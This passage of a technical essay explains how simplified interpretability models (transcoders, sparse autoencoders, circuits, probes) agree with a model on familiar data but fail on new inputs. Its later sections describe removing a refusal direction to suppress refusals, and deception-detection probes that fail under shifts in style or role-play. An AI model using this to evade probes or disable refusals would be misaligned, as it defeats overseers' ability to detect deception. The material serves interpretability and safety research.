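| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | − | + |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | + | − |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | − | − |

Agreement falls to 50%, which is chance level. The original model has not changed, and it always gave $b$ twice the weight of $a$. Variance measures only how much an activation changes, but the activation's effect on the output also depends on its weight.

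Suppose the model turns $a+2b$ into a probability with the logistic function, and that the sign of $a+2b$ always gives the correct answer. Dropping $b$ reduces the loss on familiar data from 0.073 to 0.049, because the original model is sometimes less confident than the simplified model ever is. But dropping $b$ raises the loss on new data from 0.34 to 0.72. A researcher who measured the loss only on familiar data would conclude that the simplification did no harm.

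Even when the sample is an equal mixture of familiar and new data, $a$ carries 94.9% of the variance, so the method still discards $b$, and the simplified model is wrong on a quarter of the inputs. Friedman and colleagues expect that a broader sample would narrow the gap in some cases, for instance by giving deeper brackets their own cluster centres. But they warn that a network may represent a feature weakly and still rely on it to generalise. How strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on how common the feature was in training and how hard it is to compute.

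### Matching the output or the computation

Ameisen and colleagues use "sufficiency" to mean that a simplified model reproduces the original's behaviour, and "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean that it does so by the same mechanism. They test mechanistic faithfulness by changing an activation in both models and comparing the effects.

In the invented example, the size of the change to $b$ matters. Setting $b$ to zero never alters the output on familiar data, so an ordinary ablation would also suggest that $b$ is irrelevant. But setting $b$ to −2 while $a$ is 3 flips the original model's output to minus, while the simplified model's output stays at plus. Real inputs may never produce such a large change, however, so a mismatch doesn't always matter.

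Ameisen and colleagues found that their local models predicted the effects of interventions reasonably well over short distances. One layer after a change, the effects in the local and original models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over more layers the errors accumulated, and the predicted size of the effects could be badly wrong.

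An example from Ameisen and colleagues shows how simplifying a model can hide a mechanism. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a long chain of Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer, which makes the account much easier to read. But the separate transcoders also suggested that features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce one another from layer to layer, which the merged version would hide. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function from the model's, and so go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Training on varied text and requiring the transcoder to match the model at every layer should reduce this danger but cannot rule it out.

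Researchers simplify again when they describe a feature in words. Ameisen and colleagues could check their descriptions of arithmetic features by running every sum of two numbers below 100. From examples in ordinary text, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the mistaken one implies that the feature will be active on 37 + 58. They suggest that the problem is worse for dozens of similar features related to refusing requests.

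### Neurons or a learned dictionary

Researchers started using dictionaries because individual neurons seemed too confusing to study. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. If so, researchers can't simplify the network by keeping a few neurons and naming them.

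Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimated that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide, since it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

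According to Cammarata, most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things began by detecting one thing and gradually came to detect others related to it. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Knowing this history makes the neuron easier to explain, but does not necessarily make its behaviour easier to predict, because someone who knew only that it detects "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself".

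In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to the running total as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for an unrelated one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. An automatically generated description of when the neuron is active did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts usually depend on many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts, so a researcher can still interpret them.

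Simplifying a model by keeping only some of its own neurons avoids the reconstruction error of a dictionary. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, known as experts. They set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. Like all-or-nothing attention, this rule chooses what to keep separately for each input, so it doesn't depend on directions or features found in a sample.

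Researchers still rely on data when they interpret the neurons that remain. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the test used random text for comparison, which is easier to tell apart than a passage on a closely related subject. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to read a neuron's output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that researchers compute this lens by averaging over many positions in text, some of which add enough noise to corrupt the result.

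The simplified model may also be too large for a person to understand. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number in total. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Ameisen and colleagues' dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 235 active features per token. The comparison isn't fair, because the dictionary reproduces its model much less accurately, but it shows how much detail a dictionary hides to keep its list of features short.

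Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons in 2025 and found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. But they kept only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold, which would have removed any strongly negative activations. Tigges and colleagues find that strongly negative activations matter too, so the test may have put neurons at a disadvantage.

In response to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) noted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability was supposed to help anticipate problematic behaviour in new domains. For forecasting, the most important question is whether a 2.9% rise in average loss means slightly worse predictions everywhere or much worse predictions on a few unusual kinds of text, and neither side has settled it yet. In the second case, the weak activations that researchers set to zero would correspond to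 $b$.

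## Testing simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

The invented model with two activations agreed with its simplified version on only half the inputs once the data changed. Friedman and colleagues looked for the same drop in trained networks, in a study released in December 2023 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They counted how often a network and its simplified version gave the same answer, first on inputs like the training data and then on inputs that differed in a known way. The generalization gap is the drop in agreement from the first set of inputs to the second. Because the networks were very small, the researchers could control what was unfamiliar about each test, but their results don't indicate how large the gap would be in a commercial language model.

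### Strings of brackets

The strings in the bracket task had brackets nested up to 10 levels deep. Someone guessing at random among the 20 types of closing bracket would be right 5% of the time.

Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 200,000 of these strings and sorted the test strings into three groups by how they differed from the training set. Strings in the first group had a structure that occurred in training, where "structure" means the pattern of opening and closing brackets regardless of type, so "([])" and "{()}" have the same structure. Memorizing the training strings would not be enough even for this group, because a structure with eight pairs allows $20^8$ choices of type, or about 26 billion. Strings in the second group had a structure that never occurred in training, and those in the third were nested more deeply than any training string.

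The original model was nearly perfect on new structures and about 75% accurate on deeper strings, so it had learned something more general than a list of patterns.

The researchers then projected the attention head's queries and keys onto their top singular vectors, the directions along which they vary most. With only four directions, the simplified model agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on familiar structures, so testing on those alone would have made it look faithful. Agreement fell on new structures and at greater depths. Because the original was almost always right on new structures, nearly every disagreement on them must have been a mistake by the simplified model. A researcher who relied on it would have predicted failures that didn't happen.

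An analysis of the errors found that the original model encodes whether a depth is odd or even, which is part of what the simplified model had missed. The plots had suggested that the head simply matches depths. Every bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth is odd after an odd number of brackets and even after an even number, and a network could tell which it is from a token's position without counting levels. This clue rules out half the candidate depths, including the two next to the correct one. A head that uses it should therefore confuse depth 7 with depth 5 or 9 more readily than with 6 or 8, a pattern the plots don't suggest.

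### Underestimating and overestimating a model

Making attention all-or-nothing led to the opposite error. The simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original at new depths, so a researcher who studied it would have overestimated the original's accuracy there.

A single figure for agreement doesn't distinguish missed failures from false alarms. Suppose the original model gets 75 of 100 deeply nested brackets right and the simplified model gets 77, because it corrects five of the original's mistakes and adds three of its own. A developer who uses the simplified model to look for failures finds 20 of the 25 real ones, misses five and raises three false alarms. Agreement also falls when both models are wrong but choose different brackets, even though the developer correctly predicted that the original would fail. For finding failures, researchers learn more by counting missed failures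 and false alarms separately.

Developers can correct a false alarm by running the original model on the input and seeing it succeed, but a missed failure gives them no reason to run it. Barez and colleagues list this among the field's open problems and ask whether a model has passed a safety test if researchers find no "deception circuits" in a simplified version of it. The model has not passed if the simplified version overestimates it in the way that all-or-nothing attention did.

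Some of the overestimate probably comes from how attention behaves on longer inputs. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that an ordinary attention head must spread its attention more thinly as the number of tokens grows. Let $n$ be the number of tokens and $\delta$ the difference between the highest and lowest matching scores. The softmax function, at its usual setting, then gives any single token a share $\alpha$ of at most

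$$\alpha \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

In a transformer with a fixed vocabulary, the difference between attention scores, $\delta$, has an upper limit, so every token's share of attention approaches zero as the input gets longer. Suppose the right token scores 5 higher than every other token. It gets 91% of the attention among 16 tokens, 48% among 160, and 8% among 1,600. A simplified version of the head that attends only to the highest-scoring token gives it 100% at every length.

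The limit matters at ordinary lengths too. When Veličković and colleagues ran a file of about 4,000 tokens through Google's model Gemma 2B, $\delta$ averaged 5.69 across its attention heads. At the end of the file, a head with that value can put at most about 7% of its attention on any one token. They also trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention focused sharply on the largest item in sets of that size, but spread out as they doubled the number of items.

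All-or-nothing attention helps only when the highest-scoring token is the right one. Veličković and colleagues warn that imposing it on a trained model can reduce accuracy, because on large inputs a wrong item sometimes gets the top score. The simplification can therefore overestimate a model's accuracy on some inputs and underestimate it on others. In the bracket model at new depths, it raised accuracy slightly overall.

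### From Java to other programming languages

Friedman and colleagues also trained models to complete Java code. They tested the simplified versions on Java code with deeper nesting than the training code, and on code in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified versions agreed with the original models less in the new languages than in Java, but deeper nesting in Java did not reduce agreement.

Nesting depth had caused trouble in the bracket task, so a researcher might well have tested the simplified code models only on deeper nesting. The models would have passed, and their problems with other programming languages would have gone unnoticed. They may have coped with depth in code because the number of open levels doesn't affect most of what comes next in a program, whereas it determines almost everything in the bracket task.

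The loss was concentrated on repeated words, such as variable names, which a model can complete by looking back at their earlier occurrence. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. Researchers could have found the problem on familiar data, but only by scoring repeated words separately, because an average over a whole program can hide a problem with one kind of word.

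### Narrow data as an explanation

Friedman and colleagues suggested that part of the gap arises because researchers fit simplifications to a narrow sample. This can't explain the whole gap, because all-or-nothing attention isn't fitted to any sample and still diverged from the original model. Researchers could test this explanation for the other methods by fitting the same simplification to broader data and seeing whether the gap closes.

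The most thorough test of this kind comes from engineers who shrink models to save memory rather than to understand them. In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) deleted a quarter or half of the experts in every layer of four language models that, like Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, send each token to only a few experts. They chose which experts to delete by running a sample of text through the model and scoring each expert. An expert's score is the size of its output multiplied by the weight the model gives that output, averaged over the tokens that reach the expert. Like variance, the score measures how strongly a component responds to the sample.

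Removing a quarter of the experts using an English sample lowered reading comprehension scores by a median of 1.7 percentage points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. The worst case was Alibaba's model Qwen3-30B with a sample of English parliamentary debates. Its English score fell by one point to 93.3%, while its Lithuanian score fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, which is no better than guessing among four answers. Anyone who tested the smaller model only in English would have judged it nearly as good as the original.

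Including Lithuanian text in the sample removed most of the damage. Averaged over the four models, Lithuanian scores fell 23.5 points more than English scores when the sample was English, 5.6 points more when it was half English and half Lithuanian, and 3.0 points more when it was all Lithuanian. The Lithuanian sample never significantly harmed English comprehension. The English and Lithuanian samples led to keeping 90–94% of the same experts, so a small number of experts caused the large difference in Lithuanian scores. In the last layers, eight experts receive 55–72% of the selections for Lithuanian text, and choosing by English text deletes some of them.

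This supports the explanation from narrow data, with two reservations. First, broader data helped less when the simplification was more severe. With half the experts removed, even models fitted to Lithuanian lost 6 to 15 points in Lithuanian, and researchers who simplify a model to understand it usually discard far more than half. Second, a small generalization gap can mean that the simplified model fails everywhere, so the gap means little without the scores. With half its experts removed, Gemma 4 did no better than chance in Lithuanian with all six of Rasymas and Kvedaras's samples, and in English with four of them.

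Matching the sample to the test doesn't always help. *Frequency Matters* (2026) reports that compressed models did better on a Spanish version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the sample was Chinese than when it was Spanish. On Chinese tests, Spanish samples often gave the best results. These findings may be compatible with the Lithuanian ones. Spanish and Chinese are common on the web, so models may handle them with largely the same components, whereas Lithuanian makes up only 0.17% of one recent web archive. If so, broadening the sample matters most for inputs that were rare in training, and researchers are also least likely to have examples of those ready.

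### Features with little variance

The other explanation is that a network can depend on a feature that hardly shows in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. Lampinen also worked on the bracket study. The researchers trained a small network with no attention layers to report two facts about a row of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. After training, the network reported both perfectly on rows it had not seen.

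The two facts were equally important to the network's task, but *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) attributes over 50% of the variance just before the output to the easy fact and only around 5% to the hard one. When the 2024 team kept only the top two directions, the network still reported the easy fact perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard fact stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Removing the top directions instead had the opposite effect, preserving the hard fact better.

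The network appears to have relied on the weak signal. When the researchers pushed the activations along the direction for the hard fact, they could reverse the network's answer about that fact on every test row without changing its answers about the easy one. This took a smaller push than reversing the easy answers did.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks tend to learn simple features first, and those features then dominate the activations. Training the network on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways that produce different activation patterns, which spreads its variance over more directions. The imbalance is common, but it was reversed in some of the team's image experiments.

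The 2024 paper offers this as a possible reason for the gap that Friedman and colleagues found. The odd/even code for depth resembles the hard fact, although it is easy to work out from position in a bracket string. But low variance alone isn't enough to produce a gap. In the experiment with zeros and ones, discarding the hard fact also ruined the answers on familiar rows, so an ordinary check would have exposed the mistake. A gap arises when the discarded feature is also unnecessary for getting the right answers on familiar inputs. The activation $b$ in the invented example was such a feature, because it never changed an answer until $a$ became small.

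Results from a larger network show that variance can be misleading even on familiar text. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) studied GPT-2, a 2019 language model that uses 768 numbers per token. In its middle layers, eight directions held about 95% of the variance. Keeping only those raised the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of words it is choosing between, from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions, which held about 99.9% of the variance, still left it at 145. This is a company preprint that used only 16 test passages, but the effect is too large to be due to sampling. It also suggests that a simplified model needs to be run before anyone relies on it, even if it explains 95% of the variance.

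### Later work with programs in place of attention

Nobody appears to have repeated the bracket and code experiments on large models, but two studies from 2026 replace parts of transformers with something readable and test the result on new inputs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) recorded the patterns of attention heads on simple children's stories and had a language model write short Python programs that reproduce them. They then ran the programs in place of the heads. On the stories, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. On six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning, they could replace 30–40% of the heads without significantly reducing accuracy.

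This is weaker evidence than it seems that the simplification survives a large shift, from children's stories to science questions. Hayes and colleagues found that deleting the same heads worked as well as replacing them with programs until about half the heads had been replaced in GPT-2, and about a third in the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. Many of those heads attend mostly to the first token and contribute little, so almost any harmless replacement would pass the test. The programs did better than deletion only for the heads replaced after that.

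The study also measured accuracy rather than agreement between the original and modified models. Two models that each get 60% of a set of two-choice questions right can disagree on as many as 80% of them. With 200 questions in each set, a fall in accuracy of several points could also go unnoticed. The result shows that the modified models keep most of their ability, but someone forecasting the original's answers needs to know whether the two models fail on the same questions.

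Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated whole transformers into programs. The models were small and had learned tasks such as sorting numbers, copying strings and checking brackets of a single type. The exact translation of one model, which finds the most frequent character in a string, was 16,201,616 lines long, and the researchers pruned it to three. They accepted a short program only if, on at least 90% of inputs, it made the same prediction as the model at every position that counted in training.

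A program like this can be run on a string of any length, so it gives definite predictions for inputs far longer than those in the training data. For brackets nested up to four deep, the program compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a reader can work out what it will do on a string of a thousand characters. The published match scores don't test such predictions, though, because Huang and colleagues pruned the programs on inputs of up to 150 tokens and measured the match over the same range. The models were trained on inputs shorter than 50 tokens, so some of the tested lengths were new to them, but those lengths had already been used to prune the programs.

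The method also produced readable programs only for models that generalized to longer inputs. Among those models, it succeeded on all eight sorting, copying and similar tasks and on nine of the 14 formal languages. It failed on all six tasks and languages where the model did not generalize, so someone looking for failures has no program to examine. The absence of a program is at best a weak warning that a model will fail, because five of the 11 failed attempts involved models that handled longer inputs well.

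### Remedies and their limits

If narrow data is part of the problem, researchers should fit simplified models to a broader sample. A random sample will contain few rare kinds of input, so researchers should add these deliberately and give them enough weight to affect the fit.

Researchers can also choose which directions to keep by their effect on the output. Salfati proposes multiplying a direction's variance by how sensitive the output is to it. In the invented example, the output depends on $a+2b$, so $a$ contributes a variance of 9 and $2b$ contributes 1. This raises the share of $b$ from 2.7% to 10%, but a researcher who keeps only one direction would still discard $b$, because the variance still comes from familiar data.

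The remaining remedy is to test the simplified model on several kinds of unfamiliar input before relying on it. These tests take little effort, because measuring agreement requires only the outputs of the original and simplified models, not the right answers. A single test can miss failures. The code models would have passed a test on deeper nesting but failed one on new languages, and the pruned language models passed in English but failed in Lithuanian. Separate results for each kind of prediction, such as repeated words, are more informative than one average.

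Neither broader samples nor checks on new inputs cover a shift that nobody foresaw. A broader sample contains only the kinds of input that somebody thought to collect, like the bars and grids in the early studies of the retina. To check agreement on a new kind of input, researchers have to run the original model on it, so they already know what it does with those examples. The check supports forecasts about further inputs of the same kind. For any other kind, the forecaster has to argue that the simplified model captured the mechanism on which the original's answers will depend. The bracket model showed that high agreement on familiar inputs is poor evidence of that.

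## How circuits, sparse features and probes fail on new data

Researchers who study large language models mostly use sparse autoencoders, circuits and probes. Like the simplified bracket models, all three can match a model on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. They fail for different reasons, and a developer needs different checks to detect each kind of failure.

### Sparse autoencoders and the text behind them

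Many chat models refuse harmful requests largely through one direction in their activations. Researchers find this "refusal direction" by averaging the activations at the end of harmful instructions and subtracting the same average for harmless ones. Because the direction is known in advance, it provides a rare test of whether a learned dictionary contains something the model uses.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer, each with 32,768 features and each on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a collection of web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On chat data, the two scored almost the same on the usual measure, the share of loss recovered, with 95.1% for the web-text autoencoder and 96.2% for the chat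 one.

Their features differed much more. It took more than 32 web-text features to rebuild the refusal direction better than a single chat feature did. Removing that chat feature's direction suppressed refusals on 100 harmful instructions slightly better than removing the refusal direction. Removing the closest web-text feature's direction was less effective. That feature seemed to represent mentions of harm in general, since it was often active on words like "bomb" rather than at the end of a harmful request, where the model is about to refuse.

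The researchers suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for an autoencoder to learn a feature for them. Similarly, in the Lithuanian case, engineers deleted experts that their English sample seldom used. The training text mattered more than the model. An autoencoder trained on chat data using the base model (Qwen before chat training) reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on web text using the chat model. These are preliminary results from one small model, with a single autoencoder per dataset.

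Even with suitable text, training a sparse autoencoder a second time can produce a different dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired each feature with its best counterpart in another dictionary, and counted the pair as shared if the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Larger dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

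In a comparison of nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A feature's absence from one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. An older autoencoder design gave more consistent results.

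Sparse autoencoders learn more reproducible features when trained on more data, but reconstruction scores don't show when there is enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, 5 million tokens brought reconstruction close to the level reached with 500 million, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations with known features. Three of them found only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

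### Features on shifted data

Two groups found in 2025 that probes built from a few dictionary features did poorly on unfamiliar inputs. If the features corresponded to the concepts a model uses, these probes should have done well, because a probe with only a few features has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising whether a headline ran on the front page. For eight of them, they used test data that differed from the training data, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes trained on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B often did worse on these tests than probes trained on the model's raw activations.

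The researchers first suspected that the probes included irrelevant features. They had another language model rank the features by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the low-ranked ones. This raised the AUC-ROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than it had fallen when the data changed.

In the first of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", the failure came from the most relevant feature itself. The feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC-ROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was more active on the English than on any translation, and not active on the French at all. The description fits the English examples, but anyone relying on it would wrongly predict that the feature also detects living rooms in French.

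Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful, a task closer to safety work. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some containing jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying). The unfamiliar test set used other collections of prompts and two new jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

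An ordinary probe on Gemma 2 9B reached an AUC-ROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. The best single dictionary feature could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

The team also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations to measure how much useful information the autoencoder discards. Using the reconstruction lowered the AUC-ROC by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chats reduced the drop on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039. A developer who had checked the autoencoder only on familiar prompts would have thought the discarded information was unimportant.

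After these results the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still considers them useful for exploration. In this experiment, for example, one autoencoder feature appeared to detect question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Without the autoencoder, the ordinary probe might have learned to detect question marks and done less well on the new prompts.

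### Does a circuit still work when the prompt changes?

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary". The circuit appeared to follow a simple algorithm that finds the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

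The description implies that the model will have trouble if both names occur twice, because no name would remain. Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompt variants that challenge the algorithm's assumptions, and it worked even where the algorithm should fail. They attribute this to a mechanism they call S2 Hacking, after the label for the second mention of the person who is giving. The components were right, but the description of what they do was incomplete, so a forecast based on it would have wrongly predicted failure.

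Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the circuit did not pass their hardest tests, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso later found that it fails systematically on some harmless inputs.

When researchers search for a circuit afresh after rewording the prompts, they often find different components. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. They took 1,000 prompts built from several sentence templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the sets of connections in two circuits, their overlap is

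$$J=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups had almost no overlap. Wu and colleagues found that circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in a second model. Since a task can be phrased in countless ways, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. In one case they took a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs, applied it to another sentence, and made singular verbs more likely.

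However, circuits that look different can do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens. They varied how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but each worked about as well on the other's inputs. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The search method apparently finds one of several equally good sets of connections.

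Low overlap is therefore a reason to investigate further. The more direct test is to take a circuit found on one kind of prompt and run it on another kind. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only token frequency, so their results don't show that the circuits for Wu's templates are interchangeable. But their method can detect real differences, as it did in six small models that used different components for two different rules.

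Measurements of overlap between circuits also need a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models that rate text and found 74.9% overlap in connections after rewording the instructions for Qwen2.5-7B on one task. Two halves of the original data gave only 65–70% overlap. Without that comparison, a researcher might blame the wording for differences due to sampling.

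Some circuits work on most variations of a task but fail on a particular one. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement that scored 83% on its original template, in which another noun separates the subject from the verb. Its score stayed between 81% and 88% after most changes to the template. It failed only when an adverb was added after the second noun, as in "The keys near the cabinet often", but an average over all the changes would have made it look reliable. The study suggests that the last part of the circuit may work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase.

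Researchers can also mistake a problem with the measure for a failure of the circuit. If $Q$ is how much the model's output changes between two contrasting prompts and $Q'$ is the same change with only the circuit active, then a common score is

$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q'}{Q}\right|$$

where 0 is ideal. When $Q$ is close to zero, a tiny difference makes $U$ enormous. For one sentence, Wu and colleagues saw it rise from 0.267 to about 80 as they *added* connections. They recommend caution when comparing this score between prompts, and the plain difference between $Q'$ and $Q$ shows whether the circuit really departs from the model.

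Many studies test a circuit by leaving all outgoing connections of its components intact, including connections that are not in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in their experiments. A circuit can therefore pass such a test even if it would fail with only its own connections.

### Probes that learn the wrong cue

The DeepMind probe for harmful requests worked almost perfectly on new jailbreaks, but probes for deception have done much worse on new data. Researchers usually train them on pairs of identical statements from a model, one given when it was told to be honest and the other when it was told to deceive. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe that is nearly perfect on data like its training set can do worse than chance on other data. Earlier probes had responded to negation, the probability of the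 text, its style, or scenarios that merely involved deception.

A score below chance means the probe ranks honest statements as more deceptive than lies. This can happen when a cue that went with lies in the training data goes with true statements in the new data. Suppose most of the lies in the training set contain "not" and most of the true statements don't. A probe that detects "not" will do well on that set, but will get nearly everything backwards on a set where the true statements are the negated ones.

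The relevant information may still be in the activations when a probe fails. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work in which a change of context rotates and rescales the direction that separates true from false statements. If the direction has turned by an angle $\theta$ from the one the probe learned, the average difference between the probe's scores for true and false statements is proportional to

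$$\cos\theta$$

At 60 degrees half of the original difference remains, at 90 degrees none does, and beyond that the scores reverse. A new probe trained in the new context could still succeed. The paper also cites Kumar (2026), which found that a change of style alone reduced the performance of probes on 27-billion-parameter models to chance.

A probe that has learned the wrong feature may still pass a test on new topics. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on a small Qwen model's honest answers and lies about one subject (geography, science or history), then tested on the other two. All the lies came from prompts that began by inviting the model to play a fiction game, while all the honest answers came from short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game instead of the lies. Testing on new subjects does not rule this out, because the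 game is the same in all three.

Role-play is a further difficulty because a model playing a character may say false things without trying to deceive anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on characters who say false things. One probe was trained on plain factual statements, without the formatting that marks turns in a chat, and can perform poorly when that formatting is present, so the researchers added a version adapted to chats.

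Training one probe on more varied deception may help only a little. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe improved the AUC-ROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception would have improved it by 0.108. The larger improvement depends on choosing probes after seeing the results, whereas a developer would have to know beforehand which type of deception to expect. The instructions used to create the training pairs accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, so two teams could follow the same method with different instructions and get very different detectors.

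These results are compatible with DeepMind's. DeepMind's training set contained several kinds of jailbreak and several kinds of harmless request, with formatting differences removed so that they couldn't reveal which requests were harmful. Harmful intent may also be a more uniform property than deception. DeepMind's result supports low-compute monitoring of requests, but it is poor evidence that a probe for lies will work equally well. Probes that estimate whether a model's answer is correct face similar shifts in data.

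### Interventions that use a dormant pathway

A probe can find information that the model ignores, so researchers often change the activations as well. If replacing part of an activation changes the model's answer, that part appears to hold the relevant information. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that this inference can fail when researchers replace an activation along only one direction, a method called subspace patching.

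Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $(p,q)$. The number $p$ records whether a sentence is about Mary or John, but later layers ignore it. The number $q$ affects the answer, but it is zero for both sentences, because the model passes the name along by another route. The activation is $x_A=(1,0)$ for Mary and $x_B=(-1,0)$ for John. A researcher patches along the diagonal direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

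$$x_A+v\,v^{\top}(x_B-x_A)=(1,0)+(-1,-1)=(0,-1)$$

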